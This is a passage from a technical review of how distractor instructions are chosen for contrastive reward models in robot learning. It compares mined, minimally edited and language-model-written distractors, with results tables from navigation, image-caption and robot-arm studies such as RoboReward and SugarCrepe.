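| Training | Objects moved | Task changed |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 26.8% | 24.8% |
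| Offline reinforcement learning, no replaced pairs | 37.5% | 31.3% |
| + wrong pairs for the discriminator | 38.8% | 31.8% |
| + entropy term | 41.0% | 35.8% |
| + unlabelled pairs | 37.5% | 40.5% |
| + near-matches for the critic (full CounterAlign) | 40.8% | 41.0% |
| + replaced pairs for the policy itself | 40.5% | 36.3% |

Reinforcement learning without any mining accounts for about 11 of the 14 points gained on moved objects, but only 6.5 of the 16 gained on changed tasks. This is roughly what one would hope for, since attending to the instruction matters most when the task changes. The wrong pairs add almost nothing without the entropy term. If each of the underlying figures comes from 100 trials, the difference between two rows has a standard error of about 3 points, before counting variation between training runs. The rise from 31.3% to 41.0% is therefore probably real, but the differences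 among the lower rows for moved objects could easily be noise.

CounterAlign and cloning both succeeded in about 95% of trials when the instruction was only paraphrased, but CounterAlign did slightly worse when objects looked different (81% against 86%). On a real robot, it beat cloning on all four tasks, averaging 63% against 48%, in ten trials each. On CALVIN, a benchmark with about six times as much data per task, the average number of tasks completed in a row rose only from 3.93 to 4.03 out of five. Kondoh and colleagues suggest that varied data already supplies much of what the method adds. The extra networks also enlarge the whole system during training from 3.4 to 12.7 billion parameters.

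The ablation does not compare the mined instructions with random ones, which is the most important comparison for choosing distractors. The results therefore support training on wrong pairs, but they don't show that selecting those pairs from the band improves them.

### Weighting distractors by hardness

A band includes an instruction or excludes it. Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, proposed a gradual version for models that learn from images. With a trajectory and distractors in place of their images, the sampling distribution is

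$$p_\beta(d) \propto e^{\beta\, s(\tau, d)}\, p(d), \qquad \beta \ge 0$$

restricted to instructions that are truly wrong. The concentration parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the draw favours distractors that score high. At $\beta = 0$ it is an ordinary random draw, and as $\beta$ grows it concentrates on the worst case, the wrong instruction with the highest score.

To avoid sampling from this distribution directly, Robinson and colleagues draw distractors at random and then weight each one's term in the denominator by $e^{\beta s}$, divided by the average of $e^{\beta s}$ over the draw. This undoes the dilution in large random sets. With 298 unrelated distractors and "put the blue cup on the shelf", A's lead over B in log-odds rises from 0.56 to 1.29 at $\beta = 1$. As $\beta$ grows further, the lead approaches 1.0, the value it would have if the blue cup instruction were the only distractor.

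Robinson and colleagues also proved that, with the worst case as the objective, the best possible model maps all examples of a class to a single point and places the points so that each is, on average, as far as possible from its nearest neighbour. Ordinary contrastive training can tolerate two classes that nearly coincide if most others are far apart. The worst-case objective would instead train a scorer to separate the nearest pairs, which for instructions would mean pairs like the two cups.

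In their experiments, hardness weighting raised accuracy over uniform sampling by 7.3 percentage points on one image dataset and 3 on another. On a third, the small gain disappeared as the number of negatives grew. Hardness weighting also sped up training. On the first dataset, it needed only 60 passes through the data to match what uniform sampling had achieved in 400. But when $\beta$ rose beyond a moderate value, accuracy levelled off or fell. In one comparison, $\beta = 0.5$ did best, while at $\beta = 6$ the similarities of matching and mismatched pairs overlapped heavily.

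Robinson and colleagues attribute the decline to false negatives. Without labels they couldn't exclude images of the same class, so they estimated the contribution of such images from altered copies of the original and subtracted it. The estimate is imperfect, and a large $\beta$ puts most weight on the images where its errors matter most. When they used labels to find the same-class examples for this estimate, accuracy rose with $\beta$ until it levelled off. Starting with a high $\beta$ and lowering it during training also made the initial choice less critical. *Bayesian Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2023) later replaced the exponential with a parameter between 0.5 and 1 that sets the share of true negatives drawn from the hard ones, with 0.5 meaning no preference.

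Even neighbours that are actually wrong may not be enough on their own. An agent that only pointed at the cup it was asked for would separate the two cup instructions perfectly without picking up either cup. A similar problem appeared in search. In *Embedding-based Retrieval in Facebook Search* (2020), models trained only on hard negatives could not outperform models trained on random ones, because they relied more on other features and matched the query text less well. *Understanding Hard Negatives in Noise Contrastive Estimation* (2021) reports better results with hard negatives alone. On the harder of two evaluation sets, its retrievers trained only on hard negatives, redrawn at every pass through the data, had the right answer among their top 64 in 83% to 89% of cases. An earlier system that mixed random and hard negatives reached 82%, though the systems also differed in design.

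There is less evidence from instructions and trajectories. Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Instruction-Trajectory Learning for Vision-Language Navigation*, trained agents to navigate buildings and discarded both easy negatives and likely false negatives. On the validation sets for buildings absent from the training data, a success measure that penalises detours rose by 0 to 3.4 points, but the method had other new parts too. Song, Gianni and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Alignment in Vision-and-Language Navigation through Bayesian Optimization*, kept the instruction and searched for the frames in a correct route that most confused the model when replaced. This produces hard trajectories for training a scorer, but it doesn't produce new distractor instructions for evaluating one.

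### What the task set leaves out

Mining can only find instructions that somebody has already written. If no task mentions the blue cup, the search will return some other instruction, and no distractor will expose a robot that keeps taking the blue cup. Robot data has large gaps. Wanna and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of the instructions in the robot-training datasets they examined were unique. RT-1, a widely used dataset, has 577 different instructions built from 49 words. Under 1% of commands contained a negation and conditions were about as rare, so mining would seldom find "give me the apple that is not rotten" as a distractor for "give me the apple".

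Defenders of mining can answer that repetition makes similar instructions easier to find. The 577 instructions use only 49 different words, so many must differ by a single object or relation, such as "move sponge near orange can" and an instruction to move another object near the same can. Designers can also easily search larger pools by wording, such as the robot dataset BRIDGE, which has 11,693 different instructions, and the household dataset ALFRED, which has about 126,000.

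Another argument for mined instructions is that they come with demonstrations, which a designer can use to test the scorer. For example, a designer who has videos of two different drawers opening can find out whether the scorer confuses them before training a policy. An invented instruction without demonstrations can't be tested this way, so it is hard to trust. This argument is strong for objects and places that recur across tasks, but weak for negations, conditions and unusual orders of steps, because few real instructions contain them.

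### The closest instructions may be true

The other objection is that the instruction nearest to the target is often a paraphrase of the target or a part of it, such as "pick up the red cup", and this problem gets worse as mining gets better. Suppose the pool holds both "put the blue cup on the shelf" and the paraphrase "place the red cup on the shelf", which scores the same as the target on every trajectory. The blue-cup instruction scores 3.5 on trajectory A and 4.0 on B, while the paraphrase scores 4.0 on A and 3.5 on B. Their combined contribution is the same on both trajectories, so A's lead falls back to 0.5, what it would be with unrelated distractors alone. This holds for every value of $\beta$ and any number of unrelated instructions.

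With a good scorer, the upper limit can remove such paraphrases, as intended. On the demonstration, the paraphrase reaches 100% of the target's score and the blue cup instruction reaches 88%, so a limit of 95% separates them. Robometer's scores in the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues do not allow this separation. On videos of the middle drawer opening, "open the top drawer" reached 110% of the correct instruction's score. A 95% limit would discard that instruction as a likely paraphrase, although opening the top drawer is the mistake the policy learned to make. Detecting false negatives here requires evidence from outside the scorer, such as the different arm movements in demonstrations of the two tasks.

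## The case for minimal edits of the target instruction

A minimal edit changes a single element of the target instruction, for example turning "put the red cup on the shelf" into "put the blue cup on the shelf". A designer can write this distractor even if no task mentions the blue cup. Minimal edits need no task set and work for new targets, and each one describes one specific mistake.

Advocates of minimal edits value them because each one isolates a requirement. Suppose a scorer's output were a sum with one term for each element of the instruction:

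$$s(\tau, \ell) = \sum_i c_i(\tau, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is an element such as "red" or "shelf", and $c_i$ measures how well the trajectory fits it. If the edit $d_j$ replaces $e_j$ with $x$, all the other terms cancel:

$$s(\tau, \ell^*) - s(\tau, d_j) = c_j(\tau, e_j) - c_j(\tau, x)$$

Suppose two instructions differ only in the colour of the cup. If a scorer prefers "red" on trajectories with the red cup and "blue" on trajectories with the blue cup, it must be using the cup's colour. The test needs both kinds of trajectory, because a scorer that always preferred "red" would pass a test made only of red-cup trajectories. A random distractor such as "water the plant" differs from the target in every element, so the scorer can reject it on any of them, and the result doesn't show whether it used the colour.

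If a scorer adds up a separate score for each requirement, and a distractor changes only one requirement, then subtracting the distractor's score from the target's cancels the other requirements and leaves the difference on the changed one. With one such distractor per requirement, the margin over the highest-scoring distractor is the smallest of these differences, so neat placement can't make up for taking the wrong cup. Real scorers aren't additive, so the cancellation is only approximate.

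### Kinds of edit

The table edits the target "close the drawer, then put the red cup on the left shelf" in eight ways.

| Operation | Edited instruction |
|---|---|
| Swap an object | "close the drawer, then put the red **bowl** on the left shelf" |
| Swap an attribute | "close the drawer, then put the **blue** cup on the left shelf" |
| Swap a direction | "close the drawer, then put the red cup on the **right** shelf" |
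| Swap a verb | "**open** the drawer, then put the red cup on the left shelf" |
| Reorder the steps | "put the red cup on the left shelf, **then close the drawer**" |
| Drop a step | "put the red cup on the left shelf" |
| Repeat a step | "close the drawer, **close the drawer**, then put the red cup on the left shelf" |
| Add a negation | "close the drawer, then **do not** put the red cup on the left shelf" |

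A program can make most of these edits with word lists and a parser, and a language model can write them too, as in *RoboReward*. There are many possible edits. *Auto-Comp* (2026), which generates test captions for image models, counts the wrong captions that can be made from a caption that gives each of $N$ objects an attribute. Permuting the attributes among the objects yields $N! - 1$ wrong captions, or 5 for three objects. Letting objects and attributes vary freely yields $N^{2N} - 1$, or 728 for three objects.

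Some of the operations are much less useful than others. Dropping a step often leaves an instruction that the trajectory still satisfies. Negation is a problem for scorers built on models like CLIP, which give nearly the same vector to "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass", partly because captions rarely mention what is absent (*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Such a scorer would give the target and its negation about the same score on every trajectory. With the negation as the only distractor, $q$ would stay near 0.5 whatever the robot did.

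### People who followed edited directions

The most detailed early evidence on edited instructions comes from navigation, where an agent follows a written route through a scanned building. *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions* (Zhao, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) compared machine-written directions with edited human ones to judge the quality of the machine-written directions. Direction swaps replaced words such as "left" or "into" with alternatives from a fixed list. Entity swaps exchanged the things an instruction mentions, so that "exit the bedroom" became "exit the bathroom". Phrase swaps removed or duplicated part of the instruction, or shuffled all the sentences except the last.

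Three people then tried to follow each version of the directions for 340 routes, moving through the building on a screen.

| Directions | Reached the goal | Mean distance from the goal at the end | Rated quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.1% | 2.56 m | 4.25 |
| Direction swap | 58.9% | 4.74 m | 3.67 |
| Entity swap | 51.3% | 4.71 m | 3.33 |
| Phrase swap | 62.6% | 4.07 m | 3.85 |

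Every kind of edit hurt performance, but over half of the attempts still succeeded. The directions averaged 54 words, so a wrong turn near the start still left many correct clues about the rest of the route. People also worked around the mistakes. They looked around more at the starting point and took 58 to 63 seconds on average, compared with 54 for the original directions.

These figures show that changing a few words often changes little about where people go. They don't show that the route satisfied half of the edits, because people can reach the goal without following the instruction. A contrastive score that treats every edit as equally wrong doesn't account for edits that barely change where people go. A designer could instead prefer edits that send people, or a competent agent, somewhere else.

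Some of these edits aren't minimal either. In one of the paper's examples, "take a right and wait by the couch outside the bedroom" becomes "take a left and wait by the couch inside the bedroom", which changes two requirements.

### A scorer trained on the same edits

Zhao and colleagues also trained a scorer that turns the instruction and the route into vectors and compares them. In half of its training pairs, the instruction matched the route. A quarter had an edited instruction, and a quarter had an edited route, for instance with one viewpoint replaced by another nearby.

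The table gives all results as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, in percent. AUC equals the probability that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen good example above a randomly chosen bad one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. In the main test, the good examples were directions written by people, together with machine-written ones that got at least two of three people to the goal. The remaining machine-written directions were the bad examples. Separate tests measured how well the scorer detected each kind of edit.

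| Training | Main test | Direction swap | Entity swap | Phrase swap | Replaced viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair judged on its own | 59.2 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 84.2 | 95.6 |
| + contrastive loss over the batch | 68.5 | 83.9 | 81.5 | 79.8 | 88.5 |
| + paraphrases and better word vectors | 73.5 | 84.6 | 86.7 | 82.2 | 89.1 |
| Same, with instruction edits only | 70.5 | 85.1 | 88.6 | 82.5 | 64.9 |
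| Same, with direction swaps only | 70.1 | 89.0 | 72.0 | 70.7 | 65.9 |
| Same, with route edits only | 69.7 | 71.7 | 71.4 | 69.8 | 92.4 |
| Same, with no edits | 69.1 | 71.1 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 65.3 |

The contrastive loss trains the scorer to pick the right instruction for a route from all the instructions in a training batch. The others nearly always belong to other routes, so they act as random distractors. Adding this loss raised the score on the main test by 9.3 points but lowered it by 5.9 points on direction swaps and 9.0 on entity swaps. One explanation is that the two losses compete. To tell routes apart, the scorer needs to capture roughly which rooms and landmarks each one passes, but to detect a swapped direction, it needs details that rarely help distinguish two routes.

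The drop in swap detection may be less serious than it looks, because part of the scorer's earlier skill may have been in recognising that a sentence had been edited. Before the contrastive loss, it detected swaps with an AUC of about 0.9 but was only slightly better than chance at judging real directions. The main results include no text-only baseline, so they don't show whether this explanation is right. If the skill is genuine, a designer who uses edits as distractors should care more about the swap columns than about the main test.

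In the ablations, training on direction swaps alone raised detection of those swaps from 71.1 to 89.0 but left detection of entity and phrase swaps about the same as with no edits. A scorer therefore doesn't learn to check requirements that the edits leave out. On the main test, instruction edits alone added 1.4 points, edited routes alone added 0.6, and the two together added 4.4.

The last column matters more for a reward, because a reward has to tell trajectories apart under one instruction. A scorer that has learned to tell instructions apart for one trajectory may not be able to do that. Training on edited instructions did not improve detection of a replaced viewpoint, which was 64.9 with the edits and 65.3 without them.

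*CompoSET* (2026) finds the same gap in image models. Its test keeps the caption and changes one thing in the image. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on edited captions, scored 7.0%, while an ordinary CLIP model scored 7.8%. The ordinary model divides images into finer patches, so the comparison isn't exact, but it gives no sign that training on edited captions helped with edited images. The strongest general vision-language models did better, though only when they scored each query separately.

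Trajectories can also be edited, which is easier with text logs than with video. For tool-using agents, *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) starts from highly rated trajectories and changes the assistant's text slightly, for example so that it applies an outdated constraint, while keeping the recorded tool calls and their outputs. Its benchmark combines these edited trajectories with real mistakes by several models.

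### Shuffled steps and single wrong words

Other navigation researchers changed the order of steps. Song and colleagues describe random shuffling as a common way to make wrong instructions, with keyword replacement as a finer alternative. Liang and colleagues split each instruction into steps, shuffled or repeated some at random, and rejoined them.

Their loss compares instructions with one another and doesn't use the trajectory. It pulls an instruction's vector towards reworded versions of the same instruction and pushes it away from the shuffled version and from instructions for other routes. With this loss alone, the success measure that penalises detours rose from 52.9 to 55.2 in buildings absent from the training data. The ablation doesn't test the shuffled instructions separately from those for other routes, so it doesn't show how much the shuffling contributed.

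Their filter for false negatives removes any wrong instruction whose similarity to the original exceeds 0.75. A shuffled instruction contains the same words as the original, so an encoder that is not very sensitive to word order could score it above that limit. Training would then skip the examples that could train the encoder to distinguish word order.

In *Mind the Error! Detection and Localization of Instruction Errors in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Taioli, Rosa and colleagues (2024) changed single words to create mistakes that people plausibly make, such as naming a room next to the right one. A wrong direction reduced an agent's success rate by 18.6% in relative terms, compared with 8.5% for a wrong object and 6.7% for a wrong room. Their detector, which takes the instruction and the agent's observations as input, detected wrong rooms with an AUC of 80% and wrong objects with 74%,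 but wrong directions with only 58%.

In this experiment, the agent was following the edited instruction. When told to turn left, it probably did, so its trajectory matched the edited word, and only a later landmark could reveal the mistake. The experiment therefore doesn't quite show that scorers can't tell left from right. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the route was the correct one, and the swapped word contradicted it directly. Both situations arise in contrastive scoring, depending on what the agent has done.

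### When the sentence gives the edit away

Zhao and colleagues treat "around", "left" and "right" as interchangeable in their list of directions. This works for "turn around", but it can change "go around the table" to "go left the table", which a scorer can reject without using the trajectory. The argument for minimal edits fails in such cases because the two instructions differ in how natural they sound as well as in what they require.

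The same problem appears in work on images. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARO, a benchmark of over 50,000 cases in which a model must choose between an image's true caption and an edited one. BLIP, a leading model at the time, chose the false caption "the grass is eating the horse" over "the horse is eating the grass" with 81% probability. When the edit swapped attributes, as in "the open cat and the crouched door", CLIP was right 62% of the time, where chance is 50%.

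They traced this to training on captions of unrelated images. Few images in a batch have captions that use the same words in a different order, so a model can do well while ignoring word order. To address this, they fine-tuned a model called NegCLIP with edited captions and with images similar to each other. Accuracy rose from 63% to 81% on relations and from 62% to 71% on attributes. On two tests with scrambled captions, where chance is 20%, it rose from 46% to 86% and from 59% to 91%.

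*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) later located the failure in the comparison between image and text, not within either one. *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (2025) explains theoretically how a text encoder can be nearly optimal on the training objective and still not respond to changes in word order.

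But NegCLIP's gain may not have come entirely from using the image. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, tested two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that checks grammar. Choosing the higher-rated caption beat the best of 17 CLIP models on 9 of 10 existing benchmark tasks. They then built SugarCrepe, a benchmark without these plausibility and grammar cues, and repeated the fine-tuning experiment. The table gives accuracy in percent, with 50 as chance. The older edits come from rule-based programs.

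| Fine-tuning | Replaced words, older edits | Replaced words, SugarCrepe | Swapped words, older edits | Swapped words, SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edited captions | 77.1 | 84.8 | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| Captions with replaced words | 94.5 | 88.3 | 90.0 | 74.9 |
| Captions with swapped words | 82.9 | 85.5 | 94.5 | 76.2 |
| People | 95.3 | 98.7 | 100 | 99.5 |

Training on captions with replaced words improved accuracy on that kind of edit by 17 points on the older captions but only 3.5 on SugarCrepe. For swaps, the gains were 26 and 5 points. So edited captions taught the model something about images, but most of the apparent improvement came from recognising bad sentences. Negation was the extreme case. Training on captions with an added "no" or "not" raised accuracy on such captions from 61% to 99.5%, which a model can achieve by rejecting any caption that contains those words.

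### What an odd sentence does to the reward

These experiments concern training and testing. When edits serve as distractors during scoring, oddness does a different kind of damage. Split the scorer's output into a part $f$ that depends on the trajectory and a part $b$ that depends only on the wording. With a single distractor $d$,

$$\log \frac{q}{1-q} = f(\tau, \ell^*) - f(\tau, d) + b(\ell^*) - b(d)$$

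The wording adds the same constant for every trajectory. This constant can't change which trajectory scores higher, but it can push $q$ into a range where $q$ hardly changes from one trajectory to another.

In the cup example, suppose "put the blue cup on the shelf" is the only distractor. An oddly worded version of it, "put the cup blue on the shelf", might score 4 points lower on every trajectory.

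| | A: red cup on the shelf | B: blue cup on the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the target | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Score of the natural edit | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| $q$ with the natural edit | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Score of the odd edit | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| $q$ with the odd edit | 0.99 | 0.97 |

With the natural edit, the wrong cup gets 61% of the reward for the right one. With the odd edit it gets 98%, and a yes-or-no reward with a threshold of 0.9 accepts both cups. A's margin over the distractor is higher by 1.0 in either case, so the margin is a better choice than $q$ for a designer who suspects such offsets. The designer can also estimate $b$ by averaging each instruction's score over many unrelated trajectories, and then subtract it.

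Neither repair helps if the oddness was already present during the scorer's training. The scorer can then reduce its training loss by making $b$ larger, without learning the difference in $f$ that the edit was meant to teach.

### A text-only check

The standard remedy is to show the target and its edit to a model that has no access to the trajectory and ask which is the original. The model should be right half the time over many pairs, and if it does better, the wording contains a clue to which is the original.

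Hsieh and colleagues used a stricter version to build SugarCrepe:

1. ChatGPT wrote the edits, with instructions to keep them fluent and sensible.
2. People removed edits that still described the image. Changing "child" to "girl", for example, may leave a true caption.
3. Two text-only models scored every caption. For each pair, the original's score minus the edit's gave two gaps, one for plausibility and one for grammar.
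4. A program placed the pairs on a grid according to these gaps, matched each cell with the one opposite it across zero, and discarded pairs at random from the fuller cell until both held the same number.

After the last step, each pair in which the original sounds better is matched by another in which the edit sounds better by about the same amount. The text-only models then scored between 49% and 50%. People judged SugarCrepe's swaps more sensible than the older ones in 68% of cases and saw no difference in 28%.

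More recent work uses variations on the check. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to replace one element at a time, then compares the perplexity of the originals and the edits. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. *Auto-Comp* reports that a language model without the images couldn't exploit its swapped captions. This is plausible for colours, since "a blue cup and a red bowl" is as natural as "a red cup and a blue bowl" and uses the same words.

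The check would also have been useful for Zhao and colleagues' main test, in which all the bad directions were machine-written. About 60% of the validation directions were human-written, 15% were machine-written and good, and 25% were machine-written and bad. A text-only model that merely recognised machine-written directions would have an AUC of 90%, well above the best scorer's 73.5%. The researchers avoided training on machine-written directions, so their scorer had no direct way to learn this shortcut, but the test couldn't have detected a scorer that used it.

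### What can pass the check and still mislead

A text-only check finds only the clues that the chosen text-only model can detect. SugarCrepe balances plausibility and grammar, which guarantees little about other clues. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (2025) surveyed 17 benchmarks of this kind and concluded that edits made by hand-written rules, language models and image generators all tend to introduce simple shortcuts.

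Balancing also applies to a dataset as a whole, while a reward uses one target at a time. Even if half of the edits in a balanced set sound worse than their targets and half sound better, the offset $b$ can be large in either direction for any one target. A designer who needs distractors for a particular instruction should drop edits with a large gap instead of balancing them against edits of other instructions.

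The check excludes some edits. Hsieh and colleagues left out negation, because the word "not" reveals which instruction is the distractor, and random shuffling, because the result is rarely a sentence. But people who give instructions still care about prohibitions and the order of steps. Changes of order are easier to include, since swapping two whole steps, as in the table of edits above, can leave a natural instruction.

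A text-only model also can't detect clues in the scene, such as the absence of a blue cup. Running the scorer on the first frame alone would reveal them. If the scorer ranks the target above the edit from that frame, the edit tests recognition of the scene, and a designer should replace "blue cup" with something the robot could have taken.

A scorer may also react to wording in ways that have nothing to do with naturalness. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports robot reward models that can switch from classifying a fixed trajectory as a failure to classifying it as a success when the instruction is reworded without changing its meaning. With such a scorer, a score gap between "red" and "blue" may not come from the difference in colour. The gaps between the target and a few paraphrases show how large a difference wording alone can produce, and an edit is informative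 only if its gap is clearly larger.

Even a natural edit that fits the scene may not change the score. *D&amp;A* (2026) finds that a vision-language model asked directly for a robot's progress tends to give rising rewards over the video whether or not the instruction fits. It instead has one model describe the video before any model sees the instruction, and then has another compare the description with the instruction. A designer could compare the target and all its edits with the same description, but the description must include the details that the edits change. If it mentions "a cup" without the colour, the comparison can't distinguish the target's red cup from the edit's blue one.

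## The case for distractors written by a language model

A program that changes "shelf" to "cupboard" can't check whether the room contains a cupboard. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can use a picture of the scene to write instructions that the robot could have carried out. For example, it can write "hang the cup on the hook by the sink" even if no task in the dataset mentions a hook and no one-word edit of the target would produce that instruction.

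Advocates of this approach add that a language model can grade how wrong each distractor is. For example, a robot that has put a pepper in a pot has come closer to following "put the pepper on the shelf" than "wash the dishes", but random, mined and edited distractors usually count as equally wrong.

### One video, five grades

The most detailed version comes from *RoboReward*, which addresses a shortage of failed attempts. Its main source, Open X-Embodiment, is a collection of about a million robot demonstrations, nearly all of them successful. *RoboReward* keeps each video unchanged and gives it new instructions that the robot did not fulfil. In its example, a robot places a pepper in a pot on the stove. The video counts as partial progress on "place pepper in the shelf", because the robot did handle the pepper, and as no progress on "clean the pot on the stove".

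The grades follow a fixed rubric that considers only the final state.

| Grade | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change that matters for the instruction |
| 2 | A small change, far from enough |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
| 4 | Right except for one minor requirement |
| 5 | Every requirement met |

For each successful video, the procedure has four steps:

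1. GPT-5 mini receives one frame per second, including the last, together with the original instruction. It describes the objects, the robot's actions and the final state.
2. From this description, it plans four instructions for which the video would earn grades 1 to 4, each strictly closer to success than the one before.
3. A small text-only model, Qwen3 4B, writes the four commands one at a time, with the earlier ones in view so that it doesn't repeat them.
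4. GPT-5 mini checks the instructions and their grades against the video. If it rejects the set, the procedure starts again.

The prompts limit the models to alternatives that use visible objects and require some change from the starting scene. An alternative can't be an easier part of the original task, such as "pick up the pepper", and alternatives with different grades can't be paraphrases of each other.

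*RoboReward* adds two other kinds of failure to the training data. It cuts successful videos short while keeping their instructions, and it includes about 7,300 attempts from RoboArena, a project in which people grade robot policies on real tasks.

Some simulation results also support grading. On three tasks, policies learned faster from a learned progress score than from a learned yes-or-no reward, and five grades worked about as well as a continuous scale.

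*RoboReward* describes its procedure as too slow to run during reinforcement learning. The written instructions therefore serve only as training examples.

### What the ablation shows

*RoboReward* trained its 4B model on reduced datasets to find out what each kind of failure contributes. The table gives the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the predicted and correct grades. The last row gives the error of the model before any of this training.

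| Training data | All test subsets | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without clipped videos or written instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| None (Qwen3-VL 4B as released) | 1.032 | 0.929 |

Adding the written instructions lowered the overall error by 0.375, and adding clipped videos lowered it by another 0.230. But no run removed only the written instructions, so the clips might have achieved much of the improvement without them.

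The third row is also a weak baseline, because it is worse than the untrained model. In that run, every video from Open X-Embodiment had the grade 5, so the model could learn to give such videos a 5 whatever the instruction. The written instructions may have helped mostly by correcting this. The model trained with them but without clips had an error of 1.075, still no better than the untrained model's 1.032.

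Much of the test set came from the same procedure as the training data. The overall figure is an average that weights 23 subsets equally, and 22 of them consist of demonstrations and the instructions and clips made from them. The other subset, RoboArena, consists of real attempts. It contains 1,000 of the 2,831 test items but counts for only one twenty-third of the average. On RoboArena, the three training sets led to almost the same error.

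*RoboReward* attributes this to the narrow coverage of RoboArena, which uses a single robot platform. The model had already trained on RoboArena's own failures, so synthetic ones could add little there, and they may help more on other robots. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require real failures from robots whose failures the model didn't see in training.

### Trials on a real robot

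*RoboReward* also used its larger, 8B model as the reward for training a robot arm. All policies started from the same pretrained policy and trained for 6,000 steps, with a reward only at the end of each attempt. In the comparison with human rewards, a person gave 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The table shows success rates over 20 trials per task.

| Reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
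|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The trained scorer did much better than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics. It did worse than human rewards, but the size of that gap is less certain. On the monkey task, human rewards led to 15 successes and the scorer to 10, a difference of 25 percentage points with a standard error of about 15.

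None of the trials used a version of RoboReward trained without the written instructions, so the results support the training method as a whole but don't isolate the effect of those instructions. The drawer scene also contained only one drawer, so the robot could not have opened the wrong one.

### Alternatives at decision points

A language model can also write alternative instructions for a moment partway through a trajectory. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this to train policies rather than scorers. It aims to stop policies from ignoring instructions. If every picture of a chest of drawers comes with "open the drawer", a policy can copy the demonstrations perfectly without using the words. *CAST* therefore pairs the same observation with several instructions, each with different actions.

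For a wheeled robot, a program cuts each recorded route where the robot turns sharply. At each cut, Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the camera image, the instruction and a label for the robot's movement, such as "turn right". It describes something else the robot could have done and writes a matching simple command. A separate policy trained on such commands then generates the actions for a new ending.

For a robot arm, the prompt contains the current image, the original instruction and the subtasks completed so far. If the instruction is "put the corn in the pot" and a plate is in view, the model can write "put the corn on the plate". This method produced about 500,000 alternatives for 60,000 trajectories.

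Eleven people judged 220 of the navigation alternatives and found about 70% correct. Many of the errors were new endings in which the robot would probably have hit something. Such an ending is bad training data for a policy, but its instruction could still be a usable distractor, because the recorded trajectory didn't follow it. The judges did not check whether the recorded trajectory also satisfied the new instruction, which is the most important error for a distractor.

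The arm policy trained on the alternatives succeeded in more than 30 of 60 trials with extra objects on the table, while a policy trained without the alternatives succeeded in 19. With no extra objects, the two policies succeeded in 35 and 32 trials. The alternatives helped when the scene allowed several tasks, which is also when good distractors matter most for scoring.

### Verb changes written from captions

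Researchers used language models to write wrong descriptions for training before those models could process images or video. In *Verbs in Action*, Momeni, Caron and colleagues (2023) worked with video models that recognised objects but often confused actions. They gave PaLM, a Google language model, the captions without the videos and asked it to alter the meaning of each one by changing only the action verbs. For "two brown horses eating grass", PaLM wrote "two brown horses running on the grass".

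The table compares sources of wrong captions by the model's percent correct on two tests. In the verb test, the model chooses among five captions, one of which is wrong only in its verb. In the other, it classifies human actions into 400 kinds.

| Source of the wrong captions | Verb test | Action classification |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 69.9 | 55.6 |
| Random verbs | 73.6 | 55.0 |
| Antonyms | 72.4 | 55.4 |
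| T5, an older language model | 75.1 | 55.8 |
| PaLM | 78.0 | 55.8 |

Momeni and colleagues directly compared model-written edits with edits from word lists, and the model-written ones did better. They attribute this to the nonsense that random verbs and antonyms often produce. However, the verb test came from earlier work that used T5 to write its wrong captions, so some of the advantage may come from similar wording in training and testing. On action classification, which has no such captions, the gain was only 0.2 points.

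Their more lasting contribution is a warning about balance. In ordinary contrastive training, each caption is the right answer for its own video and a wrong answer for the other $B - 1$ videos in the batch. Every verb phrase therefore has the same ratio of wrong to right uses. Written captions are only ever wrong answers. If a phrase $\omega$ occurs $S_\omega$ times in the real captions and $G_\omega$ times in the written ones, and every written caption counts against every video in the batch, the ratio becomes

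$$R_\omega = (B-1) + B\,\frac{G_\omega}{S_\omega}$$

A phrase that PaLM used often but people used rarely is then almost always a wrong answer. "Curling hair" was such a phrase, while "brushing hair" was much less affected. The trained model labeled 33 videos of hair curling as "brushing" and only 31 as "curling".

Momeni and colleagues correct this in two steps, which they call calibration. First, they count each written caption only against its own video, which removes the factor $B$ from the last term. Then they discard written captions until $G_\omega \approx S_\omega$ for every phrase. After calibration, the model called 7 of the curling videos "brushing" and 55 "curling". Accuracy on the verb test fell from 80.5% to 78.0%, but action classification rose from 54.5% to 55.8%.

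The same thing could happen to a scorer for robots. If a language model writes "put it on the shelf" as a wrong instruction for thousands of videos, while only ten real tasks involve a shelf, the scorer could learn that instructions about shelves usually fail. It could then give a low score to a robot that correctly puts a cup on the shelf. A designer who trains a scorer on written distractors should therefore limit how much more often each object or action appears in wrong instructions than in correct ones. Distractors can't create this bias in a scorer that is no longer being trained.

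### What the writer should see

The simplest choice is to give the language model only the target instruction, as PaLM was given only captions. Every attempt at the task is then scored against the same distractors, but some of them will mention objects that aren't in the scene.

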